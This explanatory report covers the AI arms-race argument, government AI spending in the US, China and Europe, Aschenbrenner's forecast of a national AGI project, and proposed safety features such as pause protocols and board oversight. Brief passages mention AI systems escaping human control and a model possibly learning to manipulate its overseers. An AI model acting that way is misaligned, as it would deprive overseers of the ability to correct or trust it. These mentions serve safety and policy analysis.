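# Government AI projects, the arms-race argument, and responses to the leaders of AI companies

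## The argument in outline

The arms-race argument about artificial intelligence (AI) explains why governments and companies keep building more capable AI even though many of the people involved call it dangerous. According to the argument, a state that expects its rival to gain power from AI pushes its own developers forward, the rival does the same, and neither dares to stop first. Most versions concern the United States and China. Some people who make the argument want their country to win, and others want a treaty. Their critics think the argument itself causes much of the harm.

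### Who builds advanced AI

Private companies build most of the leading systems. In *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, Segal names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest sources of AI innovation. He contrasts AI with nuclear physics, space flight and the internet, where public money led. The US government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in AI in the United States passed $109 billion in 2024. The ratio of more than thirty to one is rough, because the figures cover different years and the smaller one leaves out the military, but only a very large defence budget for AI would put public spending ahead. The companies that build the most capable models are called frontier developers, and the strongest ones outside the United States are in China. Segal counts forty notable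 models from the United States in 2024, fifteen from China and three from Europe.

States also take part by funding research, buying the products, helping to find land and electricity for data centres, and writing the rules. These roles can clash. Segal notes that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, while US forces were using the company's model, Claude, in operations in Iran. In China, a policy of "military-civil fusion" speeds the flow of technologies with both civilian and military uses to the armed forces.

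One argument for treating AI as a source of national power, even though it mostly writes text and code, is that general-purpose inventions have often shifted the balance of power more than particular weapons did. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with senior national security figures. They give the example of the marine chronometer, a tool for merchant navigation that let European navies threaten coasts that had been beyond their reach. They also imagine that AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress, and submarines whose value as a nuclear deterrent depends on stealth might lose that stealth. OpenAI sells to governments and gains if they take this argument seriously, but Pruet and colleagues openly acknowledge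 how little anyone knows. None of the people they interviewed expressed confidence that they could predict the outcome.

### Terms

Compute is the computing power, supplied mostly by specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI. According to Pruet and colleagues, building the largest models of early 2026 took more than ten billion times as much compute as building the largest of 2010. Segal puts the US share of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters at about 75 percent in May 2025, and China's at 15 percent.

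Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most mental work at least as well as capable people, though writers set different standards. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) measures it against the most competent humans. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (edited by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, finds that most definitions share three elements: performance at or above human level, a broad range of tasks, and some autonomy. The definition is loose enough that a few researchers already maintain that AGI has arrived.

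Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order directing the federal government to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), so the term can refer to any AI in US government documents after that date.

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make other states less safe, and they respond in kind. For example, a parent buys a heavy SUV because it protects the people inside it better in a crash. People in smaller cars are now slightly worse off if they collide with it, so some of them buy heavier cars too. Everybody ends up spending more and the roads are no safer, even though nobody meant any harm.

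An arms race is a build-up in which each rival adds to its strength mainly because the other does. A security dilemma can produce an arms race but does not always do so. "AI race" is a looser term for competition between companies or states to build the most capable AI first, and whether this competition is an arms race is disputed. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) summarises the argument of the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who thinks it fails the standard test for an arms race and is an ordinary security dilemma. He argues that AI is a general-purpose technology that no one can count like missiles, and that military spending on it falls far short of the abnormal growth that marks real arms races.

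### The five links

The argument runs as a chain:

1. States believe that a lead in AI brings a large or lasting advantage.
2. They therefore fund their developers or shield them from rules.
3. Rival states see this and respond.
4. Each side gives up caution for speed.
5. No one can stop alone.

Officials need only believe in the advantage to start the chain, and many say they do. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan treats winning the race as a national security and economic imperative, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026) reports similar worries from Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks. Karl Mueller, a contributor to the RAND collection, argues that stability depends on what leaders expect of the technology,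 regardless of what it can actually do.

To justify a race, and not just explain it, the belief behind it has to be true. A lead would have to last and turn into power. The usual reason for expecting it to last is that AI can speed up AI research, so a small gap widens by itself. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks this process has begun across the industry, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he dates a drastic acceleration to roughly the summer of 2026. It is less clear how a lead would turn into power. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would have to be, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances would stop mattering. James Fearon, another of the RAND contributors, doubts that even a huge AI-driven advantage would let a state safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, since the defender could respond with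 decoys, randomised movements and other ways of delivering its weapons.

Next, the belief has to change what governments do. There is evidence that it has affected regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how officials and industry leaders, especially in the United States but also in China, have invoked the contest since 2022 to resist domestic regulation. An effect on spending is harder to establish. Some proposals are large, such as a congressional commission's call in 2024 for a programme like the Manhattan Project, but companies expecting profits would spend heavily on AI even without a foreign rival. The argument therefore requires that state support add something the market would not have supplied. Policy has also been mixed. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington repeatedly loosened its export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to other countries,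 and take this as a sign that it was not consistently racing.

The claim that rivals respond to each other's AI projects is hard to prove. It requires that China is doing more than it otherwise would because of the United States, or the reverse. Two countries that each build AI for economic growth are modernising in parallel, and each would continue if the other stopped. Rendall and colleagues do not find China talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. But they do see how a response could start. AI capabilities are hard to measure from outside, so each side has to guess at the other's strength, and a frightened government may overestimate it.

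Competitors give up caution for speed only if safety work takes time and they fear losing more than they fear the danger. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models this with a formula in which a state's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ (psi) times its rival's, where ψ measures how much the rivalry matters. If both states have a capability of 10 and ψ is 1, each has a security of 0. If one pauses while the other reaches 12, the security of the one that paused falls to −2. If both reach 12, each still has a security of 0, but both have skimped on safety. The paper concludes that each side will cut safety work to the lowest workable level.

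That conclusion depends a good deal on the formula having no term for a loss of control, an outcome in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct them. A government that gave this outcome enough weight would have reason to proceed carefully whatever its rival did. The link therefore depends on how leaders weigh the risk of defeat against the risk of losing control. It can also hold without states, because Amodei writes of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives, and that pressure would remain even if the United States and China made peace.

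The last step in the argument is that stopping alone would be useless or ruinous, because others would carry on and overtake whoever stopped. Even Bauschard, who is sceptical of most talk about a race, accepts that the United States cannot just stop while China continues. Slowing down is different, though. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an advocate of racing whom Rendall and colleagues discuss, wrote in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could give up part of it for safety. The last step would also fail if rivals could agree to stop together, perhaps through meetings like those between Trump and Xi Jinping in 2026, and if each could check that the other was keeping to the agreement.

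### Three positions

One camp holds that the race is real and that the United States and its allies must win it, because an authoritarian state with superintelligence could dominate others or make its own rule permanent. Amodei defends a cautious version of this view. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast coming changes* summarised an earlier essay of his as arguing that democracies must outpace autocracies but avoid catastrophe on the way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, though he wants a slower pace.

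Others agree that the race is real and conclude that states must stop it. If no one can control superintelligence, the country that builds it first loses along with everyone else. Supporters of an international halt accept that it would end the United States' lead and expose some secrets to inspectors, but they think a halt is worth those losses.

A third view is that talk of a race largely creates the race. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of a Chinese dash for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) adds that treating AGI as a struggle for survival leads to secrecy and distrust, which then seem to confirm that it is one.

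These views overlap. Rendall and colleagues are close to the third camp because they doubt that China is racing now. But they also fear that China may feel compelled to start if the American story takes hold, and they see the same danger in that outcome that worries the second camp.

### The people who run the companies

A few executives decide what AI to train, how quickly, and when to release it, whereas governments place the orders in a race to build warships. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, concludes that commercial incentives will therefore directly affect national security. An event at the White House on 29 September 2026 showed how small this group of executives is. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) lists Elon Musk of SpaceX, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Amodei, Mark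 Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia among those present. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Musk's xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that day. It calls for outside evaluators and oversight by company boards and, as Basu describes it, leaves the industry to regulate itself.

The same executives advise governments, which depend on them for facts. Segal observes that the leading companies understand their systems better than regulators do. The companies also have an interest in what governments decide. Zuckerberg wrote in August 2026 of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Rendall and colleagues trace much of the lobbying on China to the technology industry, and compare it to earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. *Deep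 Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar charge about money, citing Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure project that technology companies back and Trump has endorsed. A company's interest in a claim does not make the claim false, but a government that hears about Chinese progress from a company that wants lighter rules should look for a second source.

Executives can also push for slower development. In September 2026 Amodei proposed slowing the improvement of AI models in three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, then common standards and limits on pace among companies in democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reported that Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, responded favourably. Karpf agreed that the commercial race was dangerous but objected to letting its front-runner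 set the pace while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei himself wrote that the companies could not carry out the plan alone. Anthropic committed to the evaluators at once, without waiting for its competitors, but he wrote that some of the coordination that would do most to slow the pace is legally difficult for rival firms and would need government support.

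## What governments fund, and the proposals for a single national project

The most prominent government AI programme in the United States is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The Department of Energy, which runs the programme, has 17 national laboratories and maintains the country's nuclear weapons stockpile. The programme's aim is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

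### The Genesis Mission

*Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, by the science policy think tank IFP, describes how the Department of Energy is applying AI to a list of problems and building a shared platform of datasets, AI models, supercomputers and automated laboratories for scientists. The problems include commercial fusion, faster reactor construction, a stronger electricity grid and better detection of nuclear threats. Some of the work is clerical, such as digitising old nuclear records. The executive order compares Genesis with the Manhattan Project, but IFP points out that the Manhattan Project had one goal and Genesis had 26. The list has since grown to 33, according to the department's *FACT SHEET* (2026).

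In March 2026 the department offered $293 million for research on 21 of the problems and received more than 5,000 proposals in six weeks. In July it chose 278. Universities lead 168 of these, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations 4, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). 王 (2026), in *美“创世纪计划”首批AI研究资助名单公布*, a Chinese news report relaying coverage in the journal *Science*, says that all but one of the winners get between $500,000 and $750,000 for nine months of work. If that goes well, they can apply for another $6 million to $15 million. The exception, a nuclear energy project called Prometheus, gets $60 million over three years. Its members hope to halve the 15 years or so that a new reactor design usually takes.

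Twelve larger awards worth $159 million followed in October, when the Department of Energy counted 297 projects in the first year. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI. The projects design enzymes, simulate a fusion device and help run particle accelerators, and none of them is an attempt to build superintelligence in the usual sense.

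It is too early to judge the results. The department's summary of the first year lists the 297 projects, 369 participating institutions, a new supercomputer called Lux, and $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing from partner organisations. These are all inputs, and none of them measures scientific productivity. The nine-month projects chosen in July 2026 cannot finish before spring 2027.

IFP lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia among the partners that have signed agreements with the department. Partners contribute computing power, access to models or expertise, and in return they can use the department's data and facilities. Genesis therefore gets its most advanced AI from the companies and does not compete with them to build it.

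### New money or old money

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee that the government would spend $5 billion on AI for science. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the money will come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies. Kratsios said at the same hearing that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. According to 王, the White House did not say over what period the agencies would spend the $5 billion.

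The Energy Department's share is easier to trace. The department had awarded $320 million for the platform by the time the competition for research teams closed, and was about to award roughly $294 million more. IFP finds that most of this money came from the department's ordinary annual budget, with some from a 2025 tax and spending law. The White House asked for $1.2 billion in new money for an office of AI and quantum computing, but both chambers of Congress rejected the request, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). A Senate committee's draft would allow about $467.8 million for Genesis work in the 2027 fiscal year, but Congress had not passed a budget for that year by late November. Darío Gil, the mission's director, told Wilkinson that the programme was "limited by funding".

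Scientists in other fields suspect that Genesis is growing at their expense. Nuclear physicists who depend on the department learned that it expected to cut most of their research budgets by a third in the 2026 fiscal year, although Congress had given the field strong funding overall. In their petition, *Support for research in nuclear physics*, they partly blame the lack of dedicated money for Genesis. For 2027 the White House proposed cutting the main research programmes of the department's Office of Science by $890 million, or 34 percent, according to an Energy Sciences Coalition statement on the website of the AAU, an association of research universities. Every major field except fusion would lose money. Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* reports that Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, welcomed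 the Genesis grants but worried about a proposed 55 percent cut to the NSF, which funded much of the research that led to today's AI.

Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, reports that Gil disputed claims that his office was diverting research funds. Jaki Noronha-Hostler, a physicist at the University of Illinois, asks more specifically whether the Genesis money comes out of budgets that already went to machine learning, or whether it reduces funding for theorists and the teams that build experiments.

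The public figures are not enough to settle this. The White House proposal is not law, and a House bill would give the Office of Science a 1 percent increase, to $8.5 billion, according to AIP's *The Week of May 18, 2026* (2026). The nuclear physicists' case is better evidence of a squeeze because it concerns money that Congress had already provided. But their petition also cites another cause, the department's reading of an instruction to prioritize running its research facilities.

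Whoever is right, much of the $5 billion is money that agencies are redirecting to AI from other research. That is a real change in priorities, but the arms-race argument would lead one to expect a frightened government to provide a surge of new public money, which Congress has so far refused to approve.

### Military spending and federal land

The Pentagon spends more. For the 2026 fiscal year it asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, the first time it had given them their own budget line. Most of that, about $9.4 billion, was for drone aircraft rather than general-purpose AI models. In July 2025 the Pentagon also signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Even if all of the $13.4 billion is counted as AI spending and added to Segal's figure of $3.3 billion for non-defence research, the total is less than a sixth of private investment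 in American AI in 2024.

Budget figures understate how much the government helps, because some public support hardly appears in them. In July 2025 the Energy Department picked four of its sites, in Idaho, Kentucky, South Carolina and Oak Ridge, Tennessee, for private developers to build data centres and power plants on. An executive order that month directed agencies to speed up permits for large data centres. For a company that already has the capital, getting a site with a power connection two years earlier may be worth more than a grant.

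### China and Europe

China's central AI strategy is the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued in July 2017. Under the plan, China was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its targets for the size of the core AI industry rise from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion (about $140 billion) in 2030. These are targets for what the industry should be worth, though foreign accounts sometimes treat such numbers as state spending.

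In its "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025, the State Council told ministries and local governments to spread the use of AI through science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It set adoption targets for new kinds of smart devices and AI agents of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. A government could meet these targets with good, cheap models, without having the most capable one.

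State funds supply some of the capital. A national AI industry fund registered in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion. A semiconductor fund registered in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. A domestic chip industry would reduce China's exposure to American export controls. In March 2025 the government's planning commission announced a venture capital fund that it expected to attract nearly 1 trillion yuan over 20 years for AI and several other technologies. The sum of these figures is not China's AI budget, because the funds buy stakes in companies and aim to recover their money, the venture fund's total includes private and local money that had not yet arrived, and provinces and cities run their own programmes.

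In February 2025, the European Commission announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion, most of it from private investors. About €20 billion of that is for up to five "AI gigafactories", computing centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each, where the Commission wants companies and scientists to train very large models. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, has compared the idea to CERN, the shared European physics laboratory. Britain promised in January 2025 to expand its public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. Both plans are mainly meant to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers and give local researchers and firms access to computing power.

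### Genesis beside one company's plans

Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a securities filing of 2 November 2026 (Fortune, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The Manhattan Project reportedly took about 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP) in its peak year, which would be about $125 billion a year today, with GDP at roughly $31 trillion.

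| | Amount | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genesis Mission | more than $5 billion | pledges by federal agencies, with no stated period |
| Anthropic | about $895 billion | one company's future commitments, mostly computing and infrastructure |
| 0.4 percent of US GDP | about $125 billion | one year at the Manhattan Project's peak share |

Anthropic's commitments are nearly 180 times the Genesis pledge. Spread over ten years, they would still come to about $90 billion a year, or 18 times the entire pledge. If the agencies spent their full $5 billion in a single year, it would be about 4 percent of an effort the size of the Manhattan Project.

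The three amounts measure different things, so small differences between them would not be meaningful. A commitment is a promise to pay later, which a company can sometimes renegotiate. Part of Anthropic's computing will serve paying customers rather than train new models. The GDP share reflects what a country once spent on a single weapon, and building AGI might cost more or less than that. But the gaps are wide enough to conclude that Genesis does not have the money to compete with a frontier developer at training the largest models. IFP similarly advises the Energy Department to consider coordinating others' work, because industry spends so much more on compute.

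The spending comparison does not measure how much influence a government has, because a state that spends little can still decide who may buy chips, where data centres go and which models its army uses. The comparison also leaves out secret spending.

No known public programme is a project to build AGI. Genesis uses AI for science, the Pentagon buys drones and access to company models, and China's published targets concern industry and adoption. Europe's gigafactories come closest, since the Commission wants people to train very large models in them, but it is offering the machines to others rather than directing a single effort. Secret programmes may exist, but one that matched the frontier developers would need enormous numbers of chips, a great deal of electricity and many of the same researchers, all of which would be hard to hide for long.

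### The commission's recommendation

A single national project would bring a country's most advanced AI work together in one place, under state operation or control. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended something close to this, a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*).

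The proposal was less like the Manhattan Project than its name suggested, because companies would have kept building the AI. The commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign large multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies its highest priority rating, so that suppliers would have to fill those orders first.

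Congress has not created the programme. The Genesis order, a year later, used the same comparison but did not set the same goal. The funding lawmakers are discussing for Genesis is a tiny fraction of what a race to AGI would cost.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his online essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the United States will have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. In his scenario, the leading companies merge more or less voluntarily, Congress provides trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. He expects a joint venture rather than a literal state takeover, with relations like those between the Pentagon and contractors such as Boeing.

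He expects this to happen suddenly, as the American response to COVID-19 did. In late February 2020 officials were still playing down the virus, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending worth more than 10 percent of GDP. He thinks leaders would react to AI in the same way once they saw a frightening demonstration, such as a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon, or discovered Chinese spies inside an AI company.

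Aschenbrenner's main reason for a state project is the risk of theft. Training produces a set of numbers, called weights, which are in effect the finished model, and anyone who copies them and has enough chips can run it. He doubts that a private company could protect its weights from a determined Chinese intelligence service. That would take vetting, constant monitoring, guarded data centres and help from US intelligence agencies. He thinks security alone might justify a state project, because if a rival can steal the weights, the leader's advantage and any caution it has exercised are worthless.

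He argues that superintelligence could make the whole US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. He finds it absurd that a start-up's chief executive should command something so powerful, and he trusts courts, elections and the habits of the armed forces more than the governance of AI companies. He also thinks only a government could organise the work at the scale he expects, backed by a trillion-dollar computing cluster and an alliance of democracies.

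Aschenbrenner also cites safety. He argues that competing companies might each want to delay a risky training run by three months but be afraid to, while a merged project could use some of its lead for caution. But he admits that he is not confident a government would handle this competently, and he presents the project as a forecast of what will happen whether people like it or not.

By December 2026, the period Aschenbrenner named had begun, but the government had not started a single national project. The leading developers remain separate companies that compete with one another and, under the September accord, regulate themselves. Even in its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon did not try to take control of the company. Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to the end of 2028 and could still come true, especially if the trigger is a shock, because he would expect to see no preparation in the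 months before one.

His argument from scale is weaker than it was in 2024, since a single company has now committed about $895 billion without money from Congress. His argument from theft has held up better. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that keeping weights from a motivated state may be impossible without government help. But such help doesn't require a merger, because an intelligence agency can vet staff and defend a data centre that a private company still owns.

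### Why such a project is not inevitable

The forecast treats advanced AI as a weapon in itself. For most inventions that armies depend on, including electricity, steel and computers, the US government bought what industry produced rather than gathering all the engineers in a secret project. It kept a few final steps secret, such as how to turn engines and materials into a stealth bomber. If AI is an input that each user combines with its own data and tools, governments can protect their military applications and leave the rest of the industry open.

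This comparison is less convincing if the model is the hard part. Someone who steals a model's weights needs only chips to use them, whereas someone who steals the plans of a bomber still needs factories and years of practice. Training a leading model also takes very large amounts of rare hardware, which a government can control, and the difficulty of enriching uranium offers similar control over nuclear weapons. These are good reasons to expect more state involvement in AI than in electricity, but they don't show that it must be a single project, because security rules, chip controls and inspections would address the same worries.

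A single national project could also start too late. Officials may become alarmed only when AI can already do most research by itself. By then several companies, perhaps in several countries, may have similar models, and a government that seized one of them would gain a lead of a few months at most.

A president who wanted a single project might not need to nationalise AI companies. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive compel companies to accept national defence contracts and gives the president power over the distribution of essential materials. The government could use it to claim so much compute that nobody else could train a frontier model. Lawyers dispute whether the government could go that far without Congress or the courts.

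### Safety features for a centralised project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether such a project is likely or desirable. She asks how to make one less dangerous, on the grounds that a careless one could harm national security more than leaving AI to the companies. Drawing on interviews with experts, she proposes seven features:

1. **Information escalation.** Technical staff report to the leadership at regular intervals, after each set increase in compute, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability. They also have emergency channels, a formal way to dissent and protection as whistleblowers.
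2. **Pause protocols.** The project sets limits beyond which work must stop, and both junior staff and the president can order a halt.
3. **Board oversight.** A civilian-led board of technical experts has legal power from Congress to approve or block major decisions.
4. **Audit and risk monitoring.** Internal auditors examine how the project manages risk, and a separate team estimates the probability of catastrophe at each stage.
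5. **A geopolitics division.** Its staff follow rivals' progress and prepare for crises such as stolen weights, a military threat or an attempt by insiders to seize power.
6. **A verification project.** Engineers develop ways to check compliance with a future international agreement, possibly through controls built into chips.
7. **An automated research plan.** The board limits what AI systems may do when they carry out AI research, and the project uses them to improve safety as well as capabilities.

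The rules for pausing are among the most detailed. Any member of the technical staff who suspected an imminent danger could have a training run stopped by going to one designated colleague, who would avoid contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever called the halt would send a written justification to the auditors and risk monitors within an hour. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, up to the board. Similarly, any worker on a Toyota factory line can pull a cord to stop production. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that a saboteur could abuse this power, but thinks that requiring senior approval after the first hour limits the damage.

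The project would also have to pause at fixed points: before and after the main training run, before staff use the model internally, and before the model gets access to more systems or data. Each time, the technical team would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low. Work could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved. US nuclear regulators similarly expect a reactor's designers to show that a major core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years.

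Nobody yet knows how to write a complete safety case for a model much more advanced than today's. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a project following her rules would therefore probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time. Competing companies find it hard to pause, and she notes that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less careful developer was overtaking it. A single project would have no domestic competitor and could apply one set of limits to everyone.

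A single national project would still have foreign rivals. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that when tests are inconclusive, fear of being overtaken could lead the project to accept some risk of catastrophe. She therefore wants its leaders to remain able to abandon the rapid pursuit of AGI if the evidence shows they cannot do it safely. The commission's proposal would make stopping harder, because Congress would have set up and funded the programme in order to race.

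## How fear of a rival turns into money, chip controls and lighter rules

No government has a public project to build AGI, but fear of China has shaped American AI policy anyway. This tends to happen in a loop. When the rival appears to advance, officials and company leaders call it a move in a race and use the race to argue for more spending, restrictions on the rival or fewer rules at home. People then cite the spending and restrictions as proof that a race is under way. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, call this process "discursive-material articulation", meaning that talk about AI leads to laws, chips and data centres, which lead to more talk.

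A private company can set off the loop without any government's involvement. Google DeepMind, for example, built AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. According to research by Xiao, quoted in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), Chinese military researchers consistently saw DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released a model called R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 works through a problem in steps before it answers, and it competed with the best American models despite using a small fraction of the compute that people assumed those models needed. Within days Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957. On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, then the largest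 one-day loss by any company in American stock market history. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* points out that specialists had been following DeepSeek and already knew some of its methods, though it had gone unnoticed in the wider American debate.

Liu and Widder compared how four sources wrote about DeepSeek in the months after the release: US government texts, the Chinese state news site Xinhuanet, and public discussions on Reddit and on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. Each gave a different account of the Nvidia H800, the chip DeepSeek used to train R1. Nvidia had built the chip to a reduced specification so that US export controls would allow its sale in China.

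In Washington, the H800 was treated as evidence that the chip controls had gaps. A House committee accused Nvidia of designing chips to get around the controls, and asked whether restricted chips were also reaching China through Singapore. Xinhuanet argued instead that the controls had failed and had only forced Chinese firms to innovate on their own. Engineers on Zhihu cheered DeepSeek but noted that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. People on Reddit mostly connected the chip with Nvidia's share price.

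The official accounts could also have fit a different result. American supporters of the controls could have cited a poor R1 as evidence that the controls were working and should stay, just as they could cite a good one as evidence that the controls needed tightening. The release of one model can't show whether the controls had slowed DeepSeek, because that depends on how good R1 would have been with unrestricted chips.

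R1 could also have weakened the case for enormous data centres, since it seemed to show that a good model could be built with less compute. Liu and Widder find that neither government drew that conclusion. American officials treated R1 as a reason to spend, arguing that efficient Chinese models made energy supply and faster construction more urgent. This may have been rational, because people often use more of something when it gets cheaper.

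Liu and Widder studied what people wrote, so they cannot show that it caused any particular budget or law. Xinhuanet also reflects what Beijing wants the public to read, which may differ from what Chinese leaders think in private.

### Lighter rules

On his first day in office, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had imposed basic safety reporting duties on AI companies. DeepSeek released R1 the same day. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, said R1 proved Trump right, because Biden's order had held back American companies without regard to whether China would restrict its own. R1 can't have caused Trump's decision, but his officials later used it to justify the decision.

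Trump signed a second order a few days later, telling officials to change policies that might inhibit AI development. In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race". The plan's first sentence describes a race for "global dominance", and its measures include cutting red tape and discouraging states from regulating AI. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that the idea of a race against China is central to this turn against regulation. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has applied the same reasoning to weapons. He told the armed forces to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose behaviour does not fully match what people want.

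The race argument does not always succeed. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters warned that a patchwork of state laws would help China, but Congress did not enact the ban.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri criticizes what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the view among supporters of deregulation that every month of extra speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could achieve. He argues that this view is true only if a lead lasts, rules slow companies down substantially, and getting ahead without safeguards leaves the country safer overall, and he rejects all three assumptions.

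Abiri cites a measured performance gap between American and Chinese models that fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. If leads disappear that quickly, a country that gives up safety rules to get ahead makes a permanent sacrifice for a lead of a few months. The best reply is that a few months may matter more now than when he wrote in 2025. If AI has begun to speed up AI research, as Amodei believes, a short lead could grow by itself. Arbel and Tokson doubt this because they expect diminishing returns and limits on hardware and electricity, and think a rival would catch up once its own systems began to improve themselves.

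Abiri relies a good deal on other industries to argue that rules need not slow companies down. Environmental standards did not destroy carmaking, and a review of the research on them found generally small effects on competitiveness. He also argues that clear rules attract investment by reducing uncertainty about liability. This is a fair answer to the claim that all regulation is ruinous, but a legislator can't use it to estimate how much a particular AI rule would burden companies. A rule that delayed a model's release by three months might matter more in AI than in cars.

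His case on security is stronger because many of the dangers he describes do not come from China. In the near term, he expects companies without disclosure rules or liability to make cyberattacks and mass disinformation easier. He then expects models that help small groups make biological weapons, and eventually AGI that nobody can control. All of these harms can come from a country's own models, so regulating those models can reduce the danger. American rules would still leave some of the danger in place because they would not bind Chinese developers. They might make an agreement with China easier to reach, or harder if China thought it could exploit the resulting delay.

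The competition also shapes Beijing's rules. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that Chinese policy has moved in cycles since 2017, with the balance between control and growth depending on how the leadership sees the country's technological and economic position. American race talk may affect that balance. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released its plan, "Winning the Race", and a Chinese participant complained that the opening line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one anecdote, but it shows how a document written for Americans can weaken the people in China whom American safety advocates would most want to succeed.

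### Chip controls and China's answer

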